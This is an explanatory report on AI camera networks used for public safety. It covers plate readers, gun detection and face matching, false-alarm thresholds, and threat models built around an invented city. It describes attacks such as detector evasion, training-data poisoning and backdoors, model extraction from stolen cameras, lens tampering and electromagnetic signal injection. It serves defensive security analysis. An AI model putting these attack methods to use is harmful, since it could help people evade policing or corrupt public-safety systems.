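# Attacks on and failures of AI camera networks used for public safety: threat models, evidence and testing

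## How an AI camera network works and how it can fail

An AI camera network connects many cameras to software that detects people, faces, vehicles, number plates or weapons and raises an alert when one of them needs attention. Police forces, cities, schools and transport operators run these networks. Plate readers photograph every passing vehicle. Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) traces them to British counter-terrorism work in the mid-1970s and notes that linked readers can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks. Weapon detection raises an alert when a gun comes into view. Face matching compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Search software finds footage that matches a typed description, and Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes searches for people as well as cars. Traffic cameras flag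 drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt.

In August 2026, Flock Safety, the leading American vendor of license plate readers, reported having more than 120,000 cameras in 6,000 communities. Pew Research Center compared this figure with two outside counts: roughly 110,000 cameras listed by volunteers on OpenStreetMap, a public map that anyone can edit, and as many as 175,000 listed by a private researcher. Flock does not publish its camera locations, so outsiders cannot confirm the total.

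Ellery, a small city invented for this example, has 200 identical cameras from one vendor, 160 on poles at junctions and school gates and 40 on patrol cars. Every camera runs the same firmware (the built-in software that operates the device) and the same recognition model. The vendor hosts one management server in the cloud, which configures the cameras, collects their output and sends them updates. Two operators watch the alerts at police headquarters. Each camera records about 5,000 passing people and vehicles a day, or about a million across the city.

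### From light to police response

A car passes Ellery's camera 117 at dusk. The lens focuses the light, the sensor converts it into electrical signals, and a converter turns those signals into a raw digital image. An image signal processor then makes a viewable picture from the raw image. *ILLRAW* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw images, divides a modern camera into these same components. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the processor's usual steps, including white balance, noise removal and sharpening, and notes that engineers designed them for human viewers. Errors build up from one step to the next, and the picture loses detail that recognition software could have used. At dusk, noise removal may smear the thin strokes of the characters on the car's plate before recognition begins.

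The detector, a neural network, then marks objects in the picture and gives each a confidence score. For one frame, it might output a box labelled "car" with a score of 0.94 and a smaller box labelled "handgun" with 0.41. The score ranks detections by strength, but it is not a probability unless somebody has checked it against real outcomes, so 0.41 need not mean that 41 in 100 such boxes contain a gun. ZeroEyes, an American weapon-detection company, has used two common families of detector, Faster R-CNN and later YOLO, and trained them on hundreds of thousands of its own images, according to Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System*.

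The object also has to be large and visible enough to detect. ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a rule of thumb of at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, with adequate light. In a 1920 by 1080 frame, that is a patch of about 45 by 45 pixels. The system does not detect a holstered or hidden gun.

A detector typically handles each frame separately, and a car in view for two seconds may appear in thirty frames. A tracker links those detections into one moving object, so that operators get one alert and the system can use the clearest frame. Trackers also make mistakes, such as counting one object twice. When the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a face-matching system, the software logged each run of consecutive frames as one "appearance", so a person who passed briefly behind an obstacle could be logged as two appearances.

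The system then ignores any detection that scores below the confidence threshold. Those above it can raise an alert. A plate reader also compares the plates it reads with a hotlist, a file of plates that police want to find.

An alert travels over a wired or mobile network to the server and then to a person. ZeroEyes says its analysts see the suspected gun inside a green box, enlarge the image, and either press "dispatch" or mark a false alarm. The company gives three to five seconds as its fastest time to an alert and says that weak networks at customers' sites often cause delays. In British face matching, an operator assesses the alert and passes it to an officer in the street, who makes the final decision on whether to approach the person, according to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022).

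Sometimes the human check draws on a second camera. The talk *Axon Fusus & Lightpost* (Stanford Law School, 2026) describes how officers put a plate on a hotlist so that any other connected camera would raise an alert. They then pulled up a nearby traffic camera to confirm what had happened and sent the footage to their command centre. Such a check can stop an error from becoming a police stop. Without it, a small misreading can lead to one. Engadget reports that police pulled over several Colorado drivers after plate readers confused a zero with the letter O.

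### "On-board" in two senses

The lens, sensor and image processor are in the camera, and the people in the chain are elsewhere. Vendors differ in where they run the steps in between. Axon (2026), which sells cameras to police, told Kentucky legislators that its plate readers extract the characters and issuing state on the device, while the pictures go to the cloud for processing and storage. Flock Safety's cameras send images to the cloud, where software identifies the plate, colour and make, according to a description filed in city records. ZeroEyes runs its software on the customer's premises, on video from cameras the customer already owns.

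By the vendors' own accounts, only the first of these arrangements is an on-board vision system in the sense that the camera itself runs the image-recognition model. Even such "edge AI" is often hybrid, according to Canadian Centre for Cyber Security guidance that took effect in July 2026, with local processing and a cloud service for model updates, health reports and fallback. If the mobile network goes down, a camera that reads plates on board can keep reading and store the results, while one that relies on the cloud can only store pictures to send later. However, an attacker may be able to physically reach a model stored in a camera on a pole, and the Centre warns that local processing can expose models and data to attackers.

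In its second sense, "on-board" means that a vehicle, drone or officer carries the camera. Police1 quotes Axon's claim that its in-car system scans plates across several lanes at closing speeds of up to 140 miles an hour. Sighthound's vendor page *How Edge AI Helps Drones Identify Vehicles Without the Cloud* describes detection and plate reading aboard a drone, where the weight the aircraft can lift limits the choice of camera and computer.

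A moving camera loses its connection more often than a fixed one, which delays alerts and security updates. Its view changes constantly, so it is hard to define what a normal picture looks like. It can also be stolen, so the Canadian Centre advises operators to prepare to wipe a lost device remotely and revoke its access immediately. Drones and body cameras, like cameras on solar-powered poles, have limited power, and every extra calculation uses some of it. Ellery's 40 patrol-car cameras run the same software as the 160 on poles but work under much worse conditions.

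Processing video on the device does not remove the need for a network connection. Security Today's *ZeroEyes Releases Off Network AI Gun Detection Solution* (2026) reports on a product for places with poor connectivity. The product still sends images of a suspected gun to ZeroEyes's staffed operations centre before any alert goes out.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A false alarm is an alert without a real event, and a miss is a real event that raises no alert. For a given detector and set of pictures, raising the threshold cuts false alarms and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

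The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off on street video. In 2022, about 400 volunteers made about 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory compared the video with a watchlist of about 180,000 faces, once with the volunteers on the list and once without them. The table applies the measured rates to a crowd of 100 listed people and 10,000 unlisted ones.

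| Face-match threshold | Listed people found | Listed people missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | 6 | 120 |
| 50 | 92 | 8 | 52 |
| 55 | 89 | 11 | 17 |
| 60 | 87 | 13 | 5 |
| 63 | 83 | 17 | 0 |

Raising the match threshold from 45 to 55 removes 103 false alarms but misses five more of the people police were looking for. Raising it to 63 removes the last 17 false alarms and misses another six people. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero false alarms in about 4,000 walks is still compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,300 for that watchlist. The laboratory expects a watchlist one tenth as long to produce about one tenth of the false alarms.

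At threshold 50, the false-alarm rate was 2.67% for Black women and 0.52% for the whole group. Detection also varied with conditions. At threshold 55, the system found 84% of walkers on the watchlist on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus, although different volunteers took part on the two days.

The right setting depends on who deals with the alerts. The College of Policing suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000 people in most face-matching deployments, and warns forces against chasing the highest recognition rate. ZeroEyes deliberately puts detection ahead of avoiding false alarms, because its analysts filter the alerts before anybody calls the police. Ellery would need to work out its alert volume before adopting either policy. One false alarm per 1,000 passing objects would give its two operators 1,000 false alarms a day, or one every 86 seconds.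 A rate of one in 100,000 would give them ten a day.

Queensland, Australia, uses this kind of filtering for traffic enforcement. According to an answer given in the Queensland Parliament, the camera supplier classifies the images by AI and does the first human review, and state revenue officers then decide on the fine. The Queensland Audit Office (2025) reported that in 2024 the AI made 208.4 million assessments and passed 2.7 million to the supplier's reviewers. About 137,000 reached the revenue office, and about 114,000 ended in fines. The first human check therefore stopped roughly 95% of what the AI flagged, presumably a mixture of false alarms and pictures too unclear to use. These totals don't show how many offences the AI missed, because the system is designed so that nobody has to review the rest.

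### Security, reliability and a blank screen

Information security divides harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) is the American government standard, and a Clayton State University document sets out its definitions. A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure, as when a stranger watches the live picture from a school gate in Ellery. A loss of integrity is unauthorised change or destruction, such as adding an innocent driver's plate to the hotlist, or raising the threshold so high that no gun can reach it, even though every picture stays genuine. A loss of availability is disruption of access or use, as when a feed goes blank.

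Any of these can happen by accident, which is a matter of reliability, or deliberately, which is a matter of security. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, uses an international definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a stated time and under stated conditions. Heat, dirt, a failing power supply and a bad update can all reduce it. Security means resisting someone who wants the system to fail, such as a vandal or an insider with a login, and who can choose when and where to attack.

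Suppose each of Ellery's 200 cameras works 99% of the time. On average, two are down at any moment, and if the faults are independent, it is very unlikely that more than a handful will be down at once. A burglar who covers one camera for half an hour removes 30 minutes from the network's 1.75 million camera-hours a year. This barely changes the reliability figure, but the city has no picture of the street where the burglary happened. An intruder on the management server could disable all 200 cameras at once, and so could a faulty update. Engineers therefore look for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables many devices because they share a part.

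When a camera feed goes blank, the operator sees the same black screen whether the cause is a fault or an attack. A fuse may have blown, the mobile network may be down, or the firmware may have crashed. Someone may also have cut the cable, jammed the link or switched off the stream from the server. Health reports help narrow down the cause, because a camera that still responds probably has power and a working network connection. But the camera sends those reports over the same link as the video, and an intruder who controls the firmware can falsify them.

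Even investigators with months to work may not learn why a camera failed. Cameras at three Brooklyn subway stations failed on 8 April 2022, four days before a gunman shot ten people on a train at one of them. The transit authority's inspector general found that nobody noticed the outage for a full day, NBC New York reported. According to ABC7 New York, the inquiry concluded that nobody had caused the outage on purpose, and it blamed limited staffing and inadequate training for the failure to repair it. Gothamist's *MTA had 'significant problems' in camera system oversight* noted that the cause of the original fault remained unknown. An operator at two in the morning has far less evidence, and because two feeds are already dark on an ordinary night, Ellery's operator would most likely log camera 117 as a third repair job.

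## Threat models for camera networks

A threat model is a written account of what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers could access and know, and what harm would follow. When a third feed goes dark at two in the morning, Ellery's operator has to decide whether to send a repair van or a patrol car. A threat model written beforehand would help, for instance by listing the cameras a burglar would most want disabled.

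Aribilola, Asghar and Lee (2022), in *DEMIS*, define an asset as something of value, a vulnerability as a weakness that exposes it, and an attack vector as the way an attacker gets to it. In Ellery, the hotlist is an asset, an operator's reused password is a vulnerability, and the server's login page is an attack vector. The attacks a threat model covers depend largely on where the modeller draws its boundary. Aribilola and colleagues model surveillance video that the owner has already encrypted, and an attack succeeds when somebody alters the encrypted data and nobody can spot the change after decryption. This approach suits stored footage, but it doesn't cover a burglar who hangs a coat over the lens.

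They also describe two general methods. STRIDE, which Microsoft adopted in 2002, is a checklist of six threats: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. An attack tree starts from the target and branches down into the conditions for reaching it. If the target is the picture from one Ellery junction, an attacker could cover the lens with just a coat, cut the power or switch off the stream from the server, and any one of these is enough. Switching off the stream takes both a working login and an account with permission to change streams, so the city can block that route by denying the attacker either one.

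### Assets, layouts and routes in

*The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (Kalbo, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) lists seven assets in systems whose cameras send video over ordinary computer networks: the recorder or media server, the cameras, the devices on which people watch the video, the network equipment, the video itself, the login credentials, and the data in transit. It also lists three agents that can carry out an attack: a hacker, an insider, and a "network host", meaning any machine on the network that runs malicious code, such as an infected camera.

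Some attackers take over cameras for reasons other than the video. They use a camera's bandwidth and processor in a botnet, a collection of hijacked machines that attack other targets, or they use the camera to reach the owner's other computers. Kalbo, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) argue that defenders should start from the attacker's motives and strategy, because a camera and a smart fridge may share a software flaw, but only the camera's failure helps a thief. This approach works better for burglars and spies than for botnet operators, who take whatever device they can reach, whether or not its owner has anything worth stealing.

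An outsider's access depends first on the network's layout. In a publicly reachable network, each device has a public internet address and anybody can send it data; Kalbo and colleagues found more than a million cameras exposed to the internet. A physically closed network has no internet connection. In what they call a virtually closed network, devices have private addresses and communicate over the internet through an encrypted tunnel. Suppose Ellery's cameras use such a tunnel to the vendor's cloud, but the operators log in to the management server through a web page. Anybody on the internet can still load that page. Kalbo and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a camera is safe behind its tunnel but the recorder it feeds is open to the web.

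The 2019 paper treats an attack as a chain of steps, each giving the access needed for the next, and works through chains for each network layout. Against a publicly reachable network with encrypted video, a state service might divert the traffic through its own equipment and exploit a flaw to obtain the keys, though guessing a password or tricking a user into revealing one would be simpler. Against a physically closed network, an insider or an infected storage device can bring malicious software to a viewing terminal. The software then reaches the cameras and might, for example, disable one at a set hour. Against a tunnelled network, somebody posing as a repairman could connect a small computer to the local wiring, then overload one camera, or overload the recorder and cut off all the owner's feeds. An attacker could also flood the gateway at the end of the tunnel and take a group of nearby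 cameras offline.

A closed layout stops an anonymous stranger from contacting the cameras directly, but the system is still vulnerable to anyone who can get near a cable, a terminal or an employee. Street cameras have plenty of exposed cable. The attack chains are hypothetical, but the journal version draws on practical work. Kalbo and colleagues ran known attacks on cameras and had penetration testers examine a commercial system that seaports, airports and railways use.

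### What on-board AI adds

The 2019 framework lists the abuse of machine learning as one of eleven kinds of hostile action. A camera that runs its own model gives attackers a new way in and something new to steal, and makes the update channel far more important.

AI gives attackers a new way to target a camera, through the scene it films. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that a pattern placed in a camera's view can mislead the vision system without anyone breaking into the device. Kalbo and colleagues mention markings on clothes that might help the wearer evade detection, pass as an authorised person, or set off false detections that delay an investigation. They also cite images that demand so much computation that the device slows down. False detections may take a criminal the least effort. Someone who could send Ellery's two operators a few hundred extra alerts in an evening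 would have little need to evade detection.

The model becomes an eighth asset, and Ellery has 200 copies of it on poles and in cars. An attacker can steal a copy without taking anything away from the city, which may never notice, and then test attacks on it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by an American non-profit research organisation, describes how an attacker can check once, on an offline copy, that an attack works and then use it against many devices running the same model. The owner has little chance of detecting the offline testing.

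The update channel now carries models as well as firmware, so whoever controls it also decides what all 200 cameras can recognise. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advises owners to have models and configuration files digitally signed, and to check the signatures before a device loads them. Doing without remote updates would be no safer, because known flaws would stay in place for as long as the cameras were in use. Kalbo and colleagues observed that many manufacturers could not patch their devices remotely.

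### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has three main classes of attack for systems that classify or predict, such as detectors.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong answer. For a street camera, that means changing something in the scene.

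Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. An important form is the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this is the only attack in the literature that needs control of both the training data and the later input, although an attacker who controls the source code can also plant one. In Ellery, one person at the supplier could plant the backdoor and another in the street could trigger it. The city should also ask whether the vendor retrains its model on customers' footage. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assume that data from daily operation flow back into training. If that happens in Ellery, passers-by also have some access to the training data.

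The third class is privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model. It includes model extraction. MITRE describes the usual method, in which the attacker sends the model many inputs, collects its outputs and trains an imitation on them. If the model runs on the camera, a cruder method is to read the model file from a stolen camera.

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure, parameters and training data. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers assume this much knowledge mainly to test systems against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the type of network but not its parameters. Trade articles can reveal the type of network, and they have already named the detector families that ZeroEyes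 has used.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, black-box attacks are the most practical kind, and recent methods can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure assumes that the attacker sees the classifier's output after each query. Someone who walks past a street camera wearing a test pattern doesn't see the system's scores or bounding boxes, and finds out that the pattern failed only if the police respond. This makes street cameras much harder to attack than the online services for which most of these methods were designed. Attackers can get around this lack of feedback by buying or stealing a camera of the same type, or by building a substitute model and hoping that whatever fools it also fools the real one.

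Many real attackers don't use computed patterns. Vassilev and colleagues report that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, by people using masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. They also cite a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 made to deceive it with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. That sample is biased, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. Even so, a threat model for Ellery should probably put hats, dirt and stolen number plates ahead of computed patterns.

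### Six attackers

The agents in the 2019 framework are a hacker, an insider and an infected machine. A passer-by is none of these, although Kalbo and colleagues count blocking a camera's view as a hostile action. The table instead sorts Ellery's possible attackers by the access they have.

| Attacker | Can reach | Needs to know | Can achieve in Ellery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | The scene, and perhaps the camera's housing | Nothing, to cover a lens; something about the detector, to fool it | Blank one view, avoid detection, or cause false alarms |
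| Holder of a stolen camera | Firmware, model, stored pictures and any stored keys | How to get past the device's protections | Study the model in private; use any key that other cameras share |
| Network intruder | The server's login page, the tunnel's gateway, police computers | A valid login or an unrepaired flaw | Watch feeds, alter the hotlist or thresholds, disable one camera or all |
| Insider | Whatever the job allows | Little beyond the job itself | Look up a former partner's car, suppress an alert, let somebody else in |
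| Supplier | Training data, firmware and updates | Nothing new | Put a backdoor or a fault into all 200 cameras, and into other cities' cameras |
| State service | Potentially all of the above | Whatever it can buy, steal or compel | Watch quietly for years, or disable the network at a chosen moment |

The table gives Ellery a rough order of work. Passers-by have the least reach, but they pass the cameras hundreds of thousands of times a day, so the city should be able to recover easily when one causes a failure, by using another camera on the same street or sending an officer to look. Intruders and suppliers are far fewer, but either could affect every camera at once, and extra cameras of the same kind don't help against them. For these threats, the city has to limit what one login or one update can do, for example by requiring a second person to approve a threshold change, or by sending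 each update to ten cameras before the other 190.

Insiders are hard to defend against because most of the harm they do comes from permitted actions done for the wrong reason. A login check won't catch an officer who adds an innocent driver's plate to the hotlist, but someone else reviewing the log might.

An attack can also combine several rows. For example, a thief could steal the camera from a parked patrol car and sell it to someone who copies the model and works out privately which coverings make the detector miss a vehicle. Weeks later, an accomplice could drive a vehicle with one of those coverings past any of the 160 pole cameras. Each step would look minor to the city, if the city noticed it at all, and the police would record the first as theft from a vehicle. The loss of one on-board camera should therefore count as a security incident as well as an insurance claim.

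### Four questions about camera 117

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests a smaller exercise in which the owner picks one real device and answers four questions about it. For camera 117, the answers might be as follows.

*What decisions does the device make autonomously?* An officer decides whether to stop a car, but the camera alone determines which of the 5,000 cars passing it each day never produce an alert, and nobody reviews those.

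A camera network's decisions depend on light, rain, clothing and everything else in view, along with the hotlist, the confidence threshold and each update. Anyone can alter the scene by walking into it, but only people with a login or access to the update channel can change the other inputs.

*What happens if the device fails or is compromised?* If the camera fails, the city loses one view. A compromise could do more harm, because the camera holds the model and perhaps credentials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises giving every AI system its own identity and, where possible, encrypting model files so that they work only on one device. Both measures limit the damage from a stolen camera. If the thief gets past the encryption, cancelling camera 117's credentials no longer helps much, because the other 199 cameras still run the model the thief is studying.

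If the AI stops working or can no longer be trusted, the video still reaches headquarters, where a person can watch it. This fallback is fine for one camera, but if the model failed everywhere, two operators sharing 200 feeds could give each feed about 36 seconds an hour.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends prioritizing safety mechanisms, network separation and human override where the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak. According to these answers, Ellery can tolerate losing camera 117 but not the model. The exercise reveals this only if the person answering thinks beyond the single device, since going through the questions separately for 200 cameras could produce 200 reassuring sets of answers.

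### Why identical cameras matter

Suppose that a wanted car drives across Ellery past five cameras, each of which misses 10% of such cars. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. Independence means that a miss at one camera makes a miss at the next no more likely, which may be roughly true if the causes are a passing van at one junction and a dirty lens at another.

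Now suppose that one shared weakness causes all the misses. For example, the model can't recognise a certain type of vehicle, and one wanted car in ten is of that type. Each camera still misses 10% of wanted cars, so testing any single camera gives the same result as before. But all five cameras now miss the same cars, so the network also misses 10%, which is 10,000 times as many as before.

Real networks are somewhere between these cases, and even a small shared weakness can greatly raise the chance that every camera misses the same car. Suppose 1% of cars are invisible to the model at every camera, and each camera independently misses about 9.1% of the rest. Each camera still misses 10% of cars overall, but the chance that all five miss a car is now just over 1%, a thousand times the figure for independent cameras. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the shared weakness, so adding more identical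 cameras would not bring it below 1%.

The ten per cent miss rate is an average over ordinary traffic. A driver who knows the weakness can exploit it every time, so for that driver the miss rate at all five cameras approaches 100%, whatever rate the city measured in its tests.

A second vendor's cameras would help to the extent that their weaknesses differ. They can't be assumed to fail independently without a test, since Vassilev and colleagues report that different models often learn overlapping boundaries between object classes, so an input that fools one may fool another. Using two vendors also doesn't help if both sets of cameras feed the same server. Patrols, witnesses and emergency calls fail for quite different reasons, so they may be more useful than another camera.

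### Likelihood and missing entries

The table doesn't show how often any of these threats occurs. A threat model shows that an attack is possible, but a city with a fixed budget also wants to know how many people will attempt it. Severity scores don't answer this because they describe the damage if someone exploits a flaw. Vassilev and colleagues define risk as a combination of the threat to a system and the severity of the outcome, and they leave the acceptable level to each organisation.

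MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques gives some evidence of which attacks have been used, but not how often. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has one of three labels. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 edition of the catalogue, MITRE labels evasion, poisoned training data and model extraction as Realized. It labels attacks through the physical environment, testing an attack before use, and planting a backdoor trigger in the input as Demonstrated. Flooding a system with false detections is labelled only Feasible.

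These labels cover every sort of AI system, from malware filters to chatbots, so an attack labelled "Realized" may never have been carried out on a street camera. The label is the same for one incident as for ten thousand. An attack labelled "Feasible" is not necessarily unlikely, because attacks can go unrecorded. If somebody flooded Ellery with false detections, the operators would most likely blame the software, and no incident would reach the catalogue.

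No one can prove that the list of attacks is complete either. Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their eleven types of attack with the main catalogues of the time. The NIST taxonomy had no entry for two of them, one of which was malicious code hidden in a model. ATLAS lacked five, including Rowhammer, which changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory. Some of these gaps are deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues say that their taxonomy is not exhaustive, and they leave out conventional computer break-ins and faults that involve no attacker. A team in Ellery that used only the NIST list would overlook the repairman with the small computer, and a team that used only the seven assets of 2019 would overlook the model.

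Some protections work even against attacks that nobody has thought to list. They include a second way of noticing crimes and a way to switch off the AI that doesn't rely on the AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks owners to test such overrides regularly. In Ellery, the test could be as simple as running one night shift a month with the alerts switched off to see what the two operators and the patrols still catch.

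## Laboratory attacks on the lens, the sensor and the video stream

The detector in a street camera depends on the picture it receives, which an attacker can spoil at the lens, in the sensor's wiring, or in the video stream on its way to the operators. Researchers have tried all three attacks, mostly in the laboratory, and have built ways to notice them. Printed patterns that make a detector miss a person are a different kind of attack, because they leave the picture accurate.

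### Covering, turning and defocusing

*A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) sorts camera tampering into covering the lens, turning the camera and defocusing it. Each also happens by accident. Dust or a growing branch can block the view, strong wind can turn a camera, and a camera sometimes fails to refocus properly when it switches between day and night modes. As with a blank feed, the picture alone rarely shows whether the cause was deliberate.

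Most tamper detection compares each frame with a prediction of what a normal frame would look like. The software first reduces the frame to a number, such as the amount of sharp edge in it. It then predicts the same number from earlier frames, usually by averaging them, and calculates

residual = distance between the measured number and the predicted number.

The system raises a tampering alert when the residual, the gap between the measured and predicted numbers, exceeds a set threshold. If somebody hangs a coat over camera 117, the edges of kerbs and windows vanish from the image, and the measured number falls far below the prediction.

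Averaging recent frames lets the prediction follow slow changes such as dusk, but it also makes the prediction adapt to tampering. If a coat covers the lens for long enough, the software treats dark frames as normal and stops raising alerts, then raises a new one when somebody removes the coat. A common remedy is to average only the frames that the software has already judged normal, but this is only as reliable as those judgements.

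Mantini and Shah tested ten such numbers, which they call features, on 24 hours of video from one surveillance camera. Four describe the background of the scene, four describe edges, and two describe distinctive points such as corners. They used image processing to simulate covering, turning and blurring the camera in about a quarter of the 250,000 frames, in episodes of five to ten minutes. They rated each feature by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered frame gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect feature gives 1.

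The best feature for covering scored 0.67. It compares the entropy of the frame with that of the background, where entropy measures how varied the brightness values are:

entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

and pₖ is the share of pixels at brightness level k. A frame of one uniform shade has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of about 5.5, so a plain cloth over the lens lowers it sharply. The best feature for defocusing adds up the strength of the edges, and it scored 0.62.

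At its best threshold, the entropy feature caught 37% of the covered frames and raised an alert on 7.7% of the normal ones. The edge feature caught 47% of the blurred frames and raised an alert on 21% of the normal ones. If Ellery checked one frame from each of its 200 cameras every ten minutes, a false-alarm rate of 7.7% would produce about 2,200 tampering alerts a day. Accuracy figures can hide such errors. One feature labelled every frame in the covering test as normal and was still 90% accurate, because 90% of the frames were normal.

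Commercial software may well do better. To compare features, Mantini and Shah kept one fixed threshold through a whole day and night, and they expect an adjustable one would help. They also simulated covering by filling the covered area with random texture, which adds corners to the picture, whereas a coat would remove them. They conclude that hand-designed features may not handle the variety of real tampering and recommend exploring features learned from data.

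False alarms are hard to avoid because a residual measures change, and a street changes all the time. Sunlight reflecting off the lens can hide the view as completely as a cloth. Dirt, by contrast, builds up so slowly that the prediction may adapt to it, and the picture then gets steadily worse without an alert. Nightfall changes the brightness of the whole frame, removes edges wherever there is no lamp, and may make the camera refocus. A bus that stops in front of the camera hides most of the scene. Waiting a few minutes before raising an alert prevents false alarms from the bus but not from nightfall, and it also delays the alert when a burglar covers the lens. Comparing neighbouring cameras should help more, since nightfall affects the whole street at once, while a burglar's coat covers only one lens.

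### How light and radio energy change pixel values

Nearly all new surveillance cameras use CMOS sensors, in which each pixel builds up electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of reading out these charges, called a rolling shutter. The sensor exposes one row of pixels after another and starts on the next row while it is still reading the last, so the rows of a single picture come from slightly different moments. It converts each row into numbers and sends them along a cable or circuit track to the processor.

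Because of this timing, a lamp or laser that flickers within the time of one frame brightens some rows and not others, so bands appear across the picture. A strong, steady beam drives the pixels to their maximum value, whatever the scene.

A radio transmitter near the camera can corrupt the image without sending anything through the lens. The cable between the sensor and the processor acts as a weak antenna, so the transmitter can induce a voltage in it that changes some pixel values or causes whole rows to be lost. Each pixel measures only red, green or blue, in a repeating pattern, and the processor estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. When a row is missing, the processor assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, which produces strips of false colour.

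In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) explain why it is hard to rule out signal injection, in which an attacker feeds a false signal into a sensor. Cryptography can prove that a digital message came from a particular chip, but there is no way to prove that the voltage entering the chip came from the scene. They also note that, up to then, such attacks had been openly carried out only in laboratories.

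### Three experiments with transmitters

Some early work on cameras concerned the CCD, an older type of sensor that passes the charge from every pixel, one at a time, through a single amplifier and converter. A well-timed signal can therefore brighten individual pixels. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) demonstrated this in a shielded box, adding a conference banner to an almost black picture clearly enough for Google's image-recognition service to read the text. In their scenario, the attacker can't see the camera's output to match the signal to the start of a frame, so the false image appears at a random position. The signal can add brightness but not remove it. In a more practical test, random noise cut a barcode reader's success rate to 1% at the worst camera setting, but did less harm at longer exposures.

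Köhler and colleagues also tried and failed to disturb two CMOS cameras (a webcam and an Axis surveillance dome camera). They attributed this to the CMOS design, which measures the charge inside each pixel. But their transmitter produced only a tenth of a watt, and later researchers using more power did disturb CMOS cameras.

| Experiment | Target | Distance | What the attacker needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
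| CCD, 2021 | Two CCD circuit-board cameras | 3 to 50 cm; too weak beyond that | The sensor model, and which signals affect an identical camera |
| Coloured bands, 2025 | CMOS camera module on a small hobbyist computer | About 5 cm from the cable | Which signal affects this module; nothing about the detector |
| Face recognition, 2026 | Unopened Samsung phone | 0 to 3 cm | Which signal affects this phone; nothing about the face matcher |

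Zhang, Wang and colleagues found an electromagnetic signal that laid see-through stripes of red, green and blue over a camera's picture (*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, 2025). They filmed 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with and without the signal, and ran six detectors on the results. Four detectors from the YOLO family found 71% to 77% of the labelled people, vehicles and traffic lights in the clean pictures, and 51% to 61% in the striped ones. The detection rate fell from 74.2% to 73.5% for Faster R-CNN and from 74.5% to 70.2% for DETR. These are averages over all the objects, and the paper gives no attack success rate for individual pictures.

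Faster R-CNN's better result in this test could be due to its size as easily as its design, because it was a large model and the YOLO models were the smallest of their versions. ZeroEyes has used both, but the test doesn't establish that the older choice was safer. If size is the cause, cameras on poles could be more vulnerable, because they have little power to spare and tend to run small models.

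Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, attacked a finished product, a phone. They showed 50 faces on a laptop screen and filmed each for eight seconds with the phone's front camera, then repeated this with a coil of wire held around the camera. The coil produced vertical lines in the video, which they describe as subtle to a human observer. The equipment cost about $3,400, most of it for a laboratory signal generator, and they estimate that cheaper parts would cut this to about $400.

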